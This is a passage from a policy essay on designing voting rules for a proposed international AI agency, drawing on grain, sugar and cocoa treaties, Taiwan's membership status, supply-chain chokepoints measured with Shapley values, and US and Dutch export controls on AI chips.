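The United States has the most balanced trade of the seven, and whether it counts as an exporter or an importer depends on which customs headings the treaty covers. It is an exporter of integrated circuits, with a surplus of $10 billion, but in 2024 it also imported $141 billion of computers and exported only $40 billion. If the treaty also covered computers, which would be reasonable because many AI chips travel inside servers, the United States would have a deficit of $91 billion. It would then move to the importers' chamber, where only China among the seven would have a larger deficit. It does not really belong in either chamber, because Nvidia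 wants high prices and open markets, while the American cloud companies that buy its chips want low prices and to be supplied first.

China exports many chips, even though it looks like a clear importer. Caixin's *Chips Drive China’s Electronics Exports* (2026) reported that its chip exports rose 26.8 per cent to $201.9 billion in 2025. The Star's *As China’s US exports plunge in 2025, Beijing banks on diversification* (2026) puts the number of chips at 349.5 billion, or about 58 cents each. By quantity, China exported almost three times as many semiconductors as Taiwan in 2024, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025). Trading Economics' *China Import Growth Beats Estimates* reported that Chinese chip imports grew by 9.2 per cent over most of 2025. If that held for the full year, China's index rose from 0.59 to about 0.65. As leader of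 the importers, China would represent buyers of advanced chips while its own factories competed to sell cheap ones.

Taiwan and South Korea, which seem the easiest countries to classify as exporters, would together have 746 votes, enough to carry any decision in the exporters' chamber. But South Korean companies sell memory to Taiwanese ones, so the two governments have opposing interests in the price of memory. Both countries also buy chipmaking equipment. Taiwan imported $17.6 billion of it in 2024 and exported $4.9 billion, which makes it a net importer of the equipment its chip industry uses.

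Malaysia would have twice as many votes as the United States, largely because it packages and tests chips that companies elsewhere designed and fabricated. Japan would have the fewest of the five, because its wafers, chemicals and machines come under other customs headings.

For the same reason, the Netherlands would be a small importer, with a deficit of $1.5 billion, although the whole advanced chip industry depends on ASML. It might not even have its own seat. If the EU votes as one member, as it does on cocoa and coffee, it would cast the vote, while the Dutch government would still issue ASML's export licences.

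"Consumer" is as awkward a label as "producer". After China, the largest chip deficits in 2024 belonged to Vietnam ($31 billion), India ($24 billion), Mexico ($22 billion) and Thailand ($16 billion). Vietnam and Mexico buy many of those chips to build phones and servers for export. An importers' chamber would therefore represent many assembly plants, while the country with about 72 per cent of recent AI compute would be grouped with the exporters.

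### Letting the council decide

Some countries both export and import grain, too. Under the *Grains Trade Convention, 1995* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019), the council decides at its first session which members are exporters and which are importers, taking account of their grain trade and their own views. Each group then divides 1,000 votes among its members as it sees fit, starting from a table in the treaty's annex.

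No member may hold more than 333 votes. That leaves 667 for the others, just enough for a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block a decision that requires one, whereas Côte d'Ivoire can on cocoa. The council reviews the lists of producers and consumers after three years and whenever it extends the treaty. A member that wants to change sides can ask at the start of any fiscal year, and needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

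One attraction of designation for chips is that a government's side would no longer depend on whether customs officers call a shipment a chip or a computer. Negotiators could agree that the United States is an exporter. The 333-vote cap would also suit an industry with a few very large members, as long as each chamber had at least four, because three members at the cap would hold only 999 of its 1,000 votes.

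But the choice of side matters far more for chips. A wheat exporter has little reason to pose as an importer. In an AI agency, 333 votes and one small ally would be enough to block a two-thirds decision, so each large member would ask to join the chamber where it could most easily find that ally, and its rivals could try to keep it out. The first session would be the hardest because members would have no votes until the council had sorted them into chambers, so in practice the sorting would need a consensus. The grain council inherited its membership and habits from wheat agreements that went back to 1949, while an AI agency would have no existing membership or habits to build on.

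The grain treaty also requires much less of its members, who accept the council's decisions as binding but keep complete freedom over their own agricultural and price policies. An equivalent clause for AI, leaving each government free to set its own policy on training models, would remove most of the agency's purpose. Grain exporters and importers sort themselves peacefully, but this is therefore weak evidence that chip economies would do the same.

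### Doing without chambers

The 1992 sugar treaty avoids the sorting altogether. In the International Sugar Organization's *International Sugar Agreement* (1992), all members share a single pool of 2,000 votes. A member's votes depend on a composite tonnage:

35% of free-market exports + 35% of free-market imports + 15% of exports and 15% of imports under special arrangements

The last two terms cover trade under preferential deals. A country that imports raw sugar, refines it and exports the result gets credit for both the imports and exports, so nobody has to classify it as an importer or an exporter.

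The treaty sets a minimum share of members as well as of votes, instead of dividing members into chambers. An important decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, from at least two thirds of the members voting. A routine decision needs more than half of the votes, from at least half of the members.

The original sugar formula would give China about 860 of the 2,000 votes if it were applied to the seven chip economies with exports and imports weighted equally. Taiwan would have 408, South Korea 284, Malaysia 206, the United States 143, Japan 88 and the Netherlands 12. China could block an important decision alone, and any three members could block one together, whatever their size, because such a decision needs five of the seven. The single pool removes the need to sort members into producers and consumers, but it makes the measurement problem worse because a chip now counts toward votes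 each time it enters or leaves a member country.

Sugar's members changed the formula in November 2022. The new formula, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Sugar Agreement 1992* (2023), allocates 400 votes to each of five indicators: exports, imports, production, consumption and ability to pay. It uses five-year averages and limits annual changes in a member's votes during a ten-year transition, at first to 15 per cent.

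This version suits chips much better. Production could mean advanced fabrication, and consumption could mean installed compute. Taiwan's 92 per cent share of advanced fabrication, an old figure, would give it 368 votes, and the 72 per cent of AI compute that ended up in the United States would give that country 288. Both would get substantial weight for what they do, without having to be classed as only a producer or only a consumer. The drafters would still have to argue over every figure, but an error in one indicator would affect only a fifth of the votes.

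The reformed sugar rule is the better starting point of the two precedents, although it gives up the protection that chambers provide. A head count protects small members but not chipmakers or chip users as groups, so a coalition of users could pass a rule that mainly burdened Taiwan and South Korea. Sugar's members can accept that risk because their organisation collects statistics and runs a forum. An agency with greater powers would need another safeguard, perhaps chambers defined by production stage rather than by trade.

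### Whether Taiwan can join

All these calculations assume that Taiwan is a member. The grain treaty is open to "the Governments of all States", and the sugar treaty has almost the same wording. Only about a dozen governments recognise Taiwan as a state. The People's Republic of China has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971. The UN Secretary-General receives the accession documents for both treaties and follows the General Assembly on who counts as a state. If an AI treaty copied this wording, Taiwan could not join.

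The grain treaty contains a partial solution. Its definitions of "government" and "member" include, where appropriate, a separate customs territory in the sense used in world trade law, which means a territory that runs its own trade policy, whether or not it is a state. But the article on accession still refers to states. The sugar treaty broadens "government" only to include the European Economic Community and similar organisations. An AI treaty meant to admit Taiwan would need to mention customs territories in both its accession article and its definitions.

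The World Trade Organization (WTO) did this through its founding agreement, which lets a state or a separate customs territory join. Taiwan became a member in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It sends its own delegation and has its own vote, although the WTO nearly always decides by consensus. WTO statistics also list Taiwan separately; Taiwan News reports that Taiwan's share of world exports in 2025 was 2.4 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for China.

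Taiwan has also belonged to a commodity body, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, since 1963. This precedent is less useful to a drafter, though it looks closer at first. Taiwan joined before the People's Republic took over China's UN seat, and China, one of the world's largest cotton growers, is not a member, so nobody has had to seat the two together. The committee also only advises and publishes, so membership gives Taiwan no say over anyone's production.

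The WTO is therefore the better model, although it has two weaknesses. The first is that a separate customs territory has autonomy in its commercial relations, and Beijing could argue that limits on AI training and inspections of data centres are security matters rather than commercial ones. The second is that Hong Kong is a WTO member on the same legal basis as Taiwan, so a clause written to admit Taiwan would also admit Hong Kong and give Beijing a second delegation. Hong Kong recorded $220 billion of chip exports in 2024, more than Taiwan, but nearly all of it was goods passing through. Its delegation would have more votes than Taiwan if the treaty counted gross exports, whereas counting net exports would make Hong Kong a modest importer.

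Drafters can also invent a category. The convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific provides for "fishing entities" because a treaty without Taiwan's large fleet would have achieved little. Taiwan takes part in the fishing commission's decisions alongside China. A chip agreement could likewise provide for "chip-producing entities". A smaller group such as Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, could include Taiwan more easily, but a group of American partners cannot settle how Taiwan and China would take part in the same agreement.

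AI diplomacy offers no precedent of its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined who negotiated the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention. None of the eleven non-member states that took part was from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. South Korea, Malaysia and China were therefore absent, and the negotiators did not have to settle Taiwan's status.

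### Who would cast Taiwan's votes

If Taiwan joins as a customs territory or under some new label, its government in Taipei casts its votes. The treaty's table of votes must still name it, and official statistics use different names. An International Monetary Fund series in FRED, an American economic database, is titled *Goods, Value of Exports for Taiwan Province of China*. *Top Exports in 2024*, from the Central Asian economic cooperation programme CAREC, lists the main source of China's chip imports as "Taipei, China".

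The label matters because it suggests whose total Taiwan's trade counts toward. Beijing could accept a table with a row for "Taiwan Province of China" and then claim the votes calculated from that row. In the one-chamber example based on customs exports, China and Taiwan together have 41.5 per cent of the trade. Counted as one member, they would reach the cap of 400 votes, enough to block any two-thirds decision, and most of those votes would come from factories that Beijing does not control. With two chambers, China's deficit and Taiwan's surplus would combine into a net deficit of about $156 billion, so Taiwan, the largest net exporter of chips, would not be represented in the exporters' chamber.

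The grain and sugar treaties allow proxy voting only between members, and the grain treaty only between members of the same chamber. Under these rules, Taiwan would have to join before it could ask Japan or the United States to cast its votes.

The simplest course is to leave Taiwan out, as Forethought's plan for a joint AI project does, at least at the start. In a trade-weighted agency, the formula would then leave out Taiwan's factories and divide its votes among the members. Taiwan would not automatically get observer status, since the grain and sugar treaties invite only non-member states and international organisations to observe. It attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, with Beijing's consent, but has not been invited since.

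A report from the International Coffee Organization (2026) describes affiliate members, drawn from companies and civil society, who will be able to speak but not vote. TSMC could join an AI agency on those terms without anyone having to settle Taiwan's political status. But a company would then represent the factories, while the elected government responsible for them would remain outside the agency.

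An agency could inspect Taiwan without admitting it as a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency has applied nuclear safeguards there for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan lost its membership in the early 1970s. Taiwan accepted inspections without a vote when it depended heavily on American protection and nuclear supplies. It would have less reason to accept them for chips, because other countries depend on Taiwan for those.

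## Setting votes when one supplier can halt production

Trade figures are a poor measure of dependence on a single supplier, as the 7 votes for the Netherlands showed. Unlike coffee from different countries, lithography machines and memory chips are not interchangeable.

### Supplies that add up and supplies that do not

Coffee from every exporter reaches the same market, so world supply is the sum of what each exporter ships. If exporters together ship 100 million bags and a country with 30 per cent of the trade stops, 70 million bags are left. Prices may rise by much more than 30 per cent, since people are slow to give up coffee. But a 30 per cent exporter can withhold three times as much coffee as a 10 per cent exporter, and trade-weighted votes reflect that difference.

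An AI chip needs every stage of its production, so the stage with the least capacity limits output:

coffee supply = *a* + *b* + *c* + …

chip output = the smallest of (lithography, fabrication, memory, …)

Here a stage's capacity is the number of finished chips it could support. Suppose lithography machines could support 12 million AI chips a year, foundries 10 million and memory makers 8 million. Memory then limits output to 8 million chips. If memory capacity fell by a quarter, output would fall to 6 million, but the same fractional cut to lithography would leave it with capacity for 9 million chips and output would not change. If any stage's capacity fell to zero, output would too, even if that stage earned only a small part of the chip's price.

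China's chip industry shows how the stage that limits production can change. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 Chinese chip designers competing for space at one foundry. A sixteenth designer would not increase output. Wccftech, a hardware news site, names high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck for Huawei, which had been using up a stockpile of Samsung memory from before the American export controls. Both accounts could be right for different companies or different months. A voting formula that gave more votes to suppliers at the scarcest stage would need updating whenever that stage changed.

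### The companies at each stage

ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, makes about 70 a year, at $200 million to $300 million each, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML needed decades to build a commercial EUV system, and Nikon and Canon, which led lithography for years, never built one.

If ASML stopped shipping tomorrow, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already owns, but it could not expand much and would eventually run short of spare parts and servicing. ASML therefore has much less power over this year's chip supply than over the supply five years from now. By contrast, a halt at TSMC would cut off nearly all new AI processors outside China within months.

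TSMC took 72.5 per cent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC 5.4. TSMC's share had risen from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). These figures include older kinds of chip, although processes of 7 nanometres and below now bring in 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

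TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Both figures come from the notes to a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence. Even TSMC needs years to build another plant. It announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

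In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50 per cent of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*); the shares total 101 because of rounding. Samsung had only 21 per cent a quarter earlier, so customers can shift some orders quickly. In June, Nvidia's chief executive said all three companies were qualified to supply the newest generation, HBM4 (Kim, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*).

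But none of the three has much to spare. Micron's chief executive expects memory to remain short beyond 2027, and Kim reports that Micron's new plant in Taiwan will not ship until mid-2027. A newcomer would take longer to help. The Investor, a South Korean business site, puts the Chinese memory maker CXMT's first small-volume production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, about two years after SK Hynix began mass-producing it.

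Nvidia's designs are easier to replace than one would expect from its sales. Google, Amazon and AMD already have their own AI chips. If Nvidia stopped ordering, TSMC could give Nvidia's production slots to them, although customers who switched would have to rewrite software and some would get worse chips.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together sell roughly three quarters of chip design software. Losing access to their software would delay the next generation of chips, perhaps by years, but would hardly affect chips already in production, because the foundry has the finished design files.

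| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Time to replace the main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Probably until 2030 or later |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | At least four or five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | Months for part of the supply, two to four years for a newcomer |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Vast majority | Rival designs exist; a new one takes two or three years |
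| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About 75% together | Several years |

The replacement times are rough, because nobody has had to replace ASML or TSMC.

### Measuring power by what each supplier makes possible

The Shapley value is a standard measure of a member's power in a group. It is the amount by which output rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

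A coffee exporter with 30 per cent of the trade adds 30 per cent of total supply whether it joins first or last, so its average contribution is 30 per cent. Its Shapley value therefore equals its trade share, which is a good argument for the commodity formula.

The next example is a chip that needs *N* for lithography, *T* for fabrication and either *K* or *M* for memory. A group's output is 1 if it can make the chip and 0 if it cannot. In each order of arrival, the member whose arrival makes the chip possible gets the credit. The four members can arrive in 24 orders, which are easiest to count by who arrives last.

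| Last to arrive | Orders | *N* completes the chip | *T* completes it | *K* completes it | *M* completes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *K* | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *T* | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *N* | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

When *M* comes last, whichever of *N*, *T* and *K* comes third completes the chip, and each does so in two of the six orders. When *T* comes last, the others can make nothing until it arrives, so it gets the credit in all six orders.

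*N* and *T* each have a Shapley value of 10/24, or 5/12, and *K* and *M* each have 2/24, or 1/12. If 1,000 votes are divided in these proportions, *N* and *T* get 417 each and *K* and *M* get 83 each. Sales do not enter the calculation. If *N* had 5 per cent of sales, *T* 45, *K* 30 and *M* 20, a trade formula would give them 50, 450, 300 and 200 votes.

The memory makers are weak because either can replace the other. If *M* closed, *K* would be as indispensable as *N* and *T*, and each of them would have 333 votes. With a third memory maker, as in the real industry, each memory maker would have only 33 votes, and *N* and *T* would rise to 450 each.

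The calculation above assumes that one memory maker could supply everybody, which is wrong during a shortage. Suppose instead that *K* makes 60 per cent of the memory, *M* makes 40 per cent and neither can expand. Then 60 per cent of chips need *N*, *T* and *K*, who split the credit for them equally, and 40 per cent need *N*, *T* and *M*. *N* and *T* get 333 votes each, *K* gets 200 and *M* gets 133. The memory makers together now have as many votes as lithography, divided between them by share of output. Trade share therefore still works for dividing votes within a stage where suppliers' output adds up, as coffee growers' does, but it fails when a formula uses it to compare one stage with another.

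If the treaty used the Shapley value to set votes, somebody would have to decide what counts as a stage. ASML's machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which are among the hardest parts to copy. If the drafters list Zeiss separately from ASML, *N*, *T* and Zeiss get 300 votes each, and *K* and *M* get 50 each. *T* loses 117 votes although nothing in the industry has changed. The Netherlands and Germany would have 600 votes between them as separate members, but only 417 if the European Union voted for both.

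There is also no obvious place to stop. ASML's machines use parts from more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, and some of those suppliers may be hard to replace too. The Shapley value is less useful for calculating a table of votes than for checking whether a proposed table fails to account for a member the others cannot do without.

The Netherlands or Taiwan could stop the chips that a decision depends on, even without any votes. Giving them more votes would add a second way to block a decision, and would reward them for being able to obstruct other members. Supporters of extra votes can argue that a decision achieves little if a member with this power opposes it. But halting production does not affect chips already in data centres, at least until they become outdated.

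### Companies have the capacity, governments get the votes

A treaty gives votes to governments, but ASML, TSMC and the memory makers decide what to build and whom to serve. A government can usually stop a domestic company from exporting by refusing it a licence, but has much more trouble making it build a factory or sell at an affordable price. A government with a chokepoint at home, a step where one supplier can halt the whole chain, can therefore block supply but do little to increase it.

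Even the power to block supply may be shared. Jacobs recounts in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. Because ASML also relies on California for its light source and on Germany for its mirrors, a voting formula would credit the Dutch government with a power that Washington and Berlin also have.

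TSMC has most of its plants in Taiwan, but foreign investors own most of its shares and American companies place most of its orders. America's Micron is building in Taiwan and Singapore. Samsung and SK Hynix run memory plants in China (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). Allocating votes by plant location would give China votes for Korean factories, while allocating them by headquarters would give South Korea votes for factories that Beijing could close.

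SMIC fits the commodity model far better. Its main plants are in China, and Chinese customers provided 90.8 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). A rule that treats a company and its government as one actor would describe China's supply chain more accurately than the supply chain that runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States.

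Assigning companies to governments can also change the Shapley values greatly. Suppose the members are the Netherlands, Taiwan, the United States and South Korea, and nobody can make an AI chip without American design. If Micron, an American company, could expand to supply everyone with high-bandwidth memory, the other three members could make chips without South Korea. They would get 333 votes each and South Korea would get none, although its two companies earn 83 per cent of the revenue from that memory.

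If Micron could not expand at all, it could equip only about 18 per cent of the chips, and the other 82 per cent would need all four members. South Korea would then get a quarter of the credit for that 82 per cent, or 205 votes, and the other three would get 265 each. South Korea's actual vote count should be between 0 and 205, depending on how many years the drafters give Micron to build factories. South Korean negotiators would presumably argue for a short period and American ones for a long one.

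### Why concentration may help an agency

A supporter of an AI agency can welcome this concentration. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with nuclear dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each such good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three, and often just one.

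Belfield proposes an agreement under which governments would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that follow an AI agency's safety rules. He thinks only a small group would need to participate actively, since the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry of chips could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Buyers could not escape the rules for long by stockpiling, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

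Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. They point out that concentrating compute in fewer places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest starting with memory production, processor fabrication, packaging and server assembly, along with key equipment such as EUV machines.

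Because chip production is so concentrated, monitoring it is more practical. Inspectors can watch two or three plants far more easily than thousands of cocoa farms, and they need to track where chips go however votes are distributed. Concentration helps less with reaching agreement. Five governments are easier to bring together than fifty, but if the plan needs all five, each can hold out for better terms. That comes close to requiring unanimity, whatever votes the treaty assigns.

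Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Its members would broadly agree on how to use the chokepoints. If the United States and China both belonged, China would be one of the largest members and would be trying to eliminate the chokepoints.

### Commodities with few suppliers

The supply of some commodities was also concentrated. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand accounted for most of the world's natural rubber exports under the 1979 agreement and its successors, which used a buffer stock. The arrangement ended in 1999, after Malaysia and Thailand decided to leave.

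The rubber and cocoa agreements show that a commodity council with trade-weighted votes can survive with a few dominant exporters, though it may not survive their departure. Côte d'Ivoire accounts for 47 per cent of cocoa exports among the treaty's members, well above Samsung's or Micron's share of high-bandwidth memory. But neither agreement had to divide votes among suppliers of different products that are all necessary for production.

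### How far China has got with substitutes

A chokepoint may not last, because using it gives customers a reason to find another supplier. ASML's finance chief argued that the MATCH Act, a proposed American law on chipmaking equipment, would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it wants to keep selling to China. Observers whom Ma cites in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, call China's shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

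In lithography, the shift is far from complete. Chinese researchers in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using some components from older ASML equipment, according to a Reuters investigation that Jacobs summarises. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The official target for a working chip is 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within the next decade.

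In October 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts. The sources ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019 produced about 250 watts. Langdao also appears to measure power where the light forms, before some is lost inside the machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company displayed the device without switching it on and needs another three to five years to bring it to market. Langdao would then have a working light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine.

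China is doing better with other equipment. Bernstein, a research firm, expects domestic suppliers' share of China's market for wafer-making tools to rise from 28 per cent in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028, Soha reports. That would make Chinese factories less dependent on American and Japanese toolmakers but would not replace ASML.

SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, but this costs more. It is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces such chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Across all its products, SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not fully meet demand. Its record revenue is weak evidence of progress in AI processors because SMIC attributed most of the extra demand to other chips, such as those that manage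 power in AI data centres.

MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report, based on unnamed sources, that China could make about 20,000 wafers a month with 7- and 5-nanometre processes and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The article also mentions a rumour that only 30 per cent of the chips on SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers work. If that is true, wafer counts overstate China's output of working chips.

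Memory may hold China back longer than fabrication. CXMT had 9 per cent of revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Most of that came from ordinary memory. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that analysts in late 2025 put CXMT three to four years behind the leading companies. A year later, Huawei was shipping high-bandwidth memory without naming its maker, but Downing found no Chinese company producing it in volume.

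So far, China's substitutes have mostly created a new chokepoint at home. Huawei and the AI chip designer Cambricon have no domestic alternative to SMIC, which has been raising its prices. If SMIC's 7-nanometre plants closed, China's chip supply chain would stop, much as the chain that relies on TSMC would stop without it.

A successful substitute could still change the allocation of votes suddenly. If China began selling EUV machines as good as ASML's to any foundry that wanted them, ASML's 417 votes in the example with *N*, *T*, *K* and *M* would fall to 117, and the new supplier would also get 117. *T* would rise to 533 because it would be the only supplier nobody could replace. ASML's sales might have hardly changed by then, so a three-year average of trade would not reflect the shift.

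China is more likely to keep the machines for its own foundries at first. It would then have a second complete supply chain, and the output of the two chains could be added together, as coffee from different countries can. If the Chinese chain made 20 per cent of the world's AI chips, China would get 200 votes and the members of the other chain would share the remaining 800 in the same proportions as before.

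The council would have to decide when a substitute counts. It could choose the first prototype, the first working chip or the start of mass production, and for EUV machines these may be ten years or more apart. China would want an early date to gain votes, unless it preferred to keep its progress secret.

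## Allowing for export controls and military use

China is developing its own chipmaking machines and memory largely because other governments will not let it buy the best ones. Cocoa traders do not face such restrictions because cocoa raises no comparable military concerns. AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The processors that run a chatbot can also analyze satellite pictures, help engineers design weapons or search for flaws in another country's computer networks. Several governments that would hold many votes in an AI agency therefore already decide, under their own laws, which other countries may have the best chips.

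### How a chip export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to sell certain goods to certain buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. Its latest rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to close a gap that let companies avoid existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

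Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which it defines by technical performance instead of customs heading. The list covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Supporters of counting chips by performance can point out that American law already does so.

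China has needed licences for such chips for years. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. BIS decides on licences case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies with American headquarters can ship to their own data centres in these five countries without a licence if they meet monthly reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

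The control on use applies everywhere. A seller needs a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries on the same list. BIS adds together the chips at linked sites, so splitting them up doesn't avoid the limit. Computing that companies use only to recommend products or content is exempt, but the exemption requires a report.

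National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why BIS wanted this control. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them, and several Southeast Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips.

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also because 1,000 H100s are over the limit for Chinese users. If an American company owned the data centre and the seller filed its reports, only the limit on Chinese users would matter. The owner could rent 500 of the chips to the developer without a licence, because they come to about 8 million TPP, which is under the limit.

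Permission can also lapse after delivery. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers and passes the limit, it needs authorisation for chips it already has. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. An American office can therefore change how much computing power a Chinese company has without stopping any shipments.

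### Controls on goods made in other countries

TSMC can make a processor in Taiwan and ship it to Malaysia without the chip passing through the United States. Washington claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product can fall under the rule even if it has no American parts, because its maker used American design software or equipment. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further for chipmaking machines, claiming authority over foreign machines that contain any American chip and telling exporters to presume that all of them do.

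The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the rule for advanced chips in November 2026. A controlled chip made abroad stays under US export controls when a manufacturer builds it into a server in another country.

The November changes also affect foundries. A foundry must presume that certain chips made with advanced processes are AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to do so. TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The checks can cover chips for phones and cars, because the presumption applies to processes up to about ten years old. An American rule thus delayed Taiwanese exports that would count towards Taiwan's votes under a trade formula.

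Congress may soon extend this authority over Dutch machines. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and has restricted the best of its older deep ultraviolet machines since 2023. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act would cover most of the rest. According to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), the Senate version would first give Washington 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to ask allies to adopt similar restrictions. If the talks failed and more delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself, along with repairs and software updates at certain Chinese factories.

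The House version allows 240 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that opposes the bill. It also describes a quieter method. In 2024, ASML told its shareholders that licensing for two of its machines would move from the American government to the Dutch one because The Hague had updated its controls.

The Dutch government calls the US MATCH Act's limits on ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the government's grounds as sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. On 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to keep the bill from passing. The European Union also objects. Its trade commissioner, Maroš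 Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate their controls and not impose them on one another, according to the Lithuanian news report *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* (tv3.lt).

These objections have not stopped the bill so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

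The dispute matters when deciding how many votes the Netherlands should have. Suppose an AI agency's council voted to let ASML repair machines in China under inspection, and the Dutch government agreed. If the MATCH Act were law, the Commerce Department could still refuse the licence, however many votes the Netherlands had, and ASML could hardly ignore the refusal while it depends on American parts and customers.

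### China's controls on minerals

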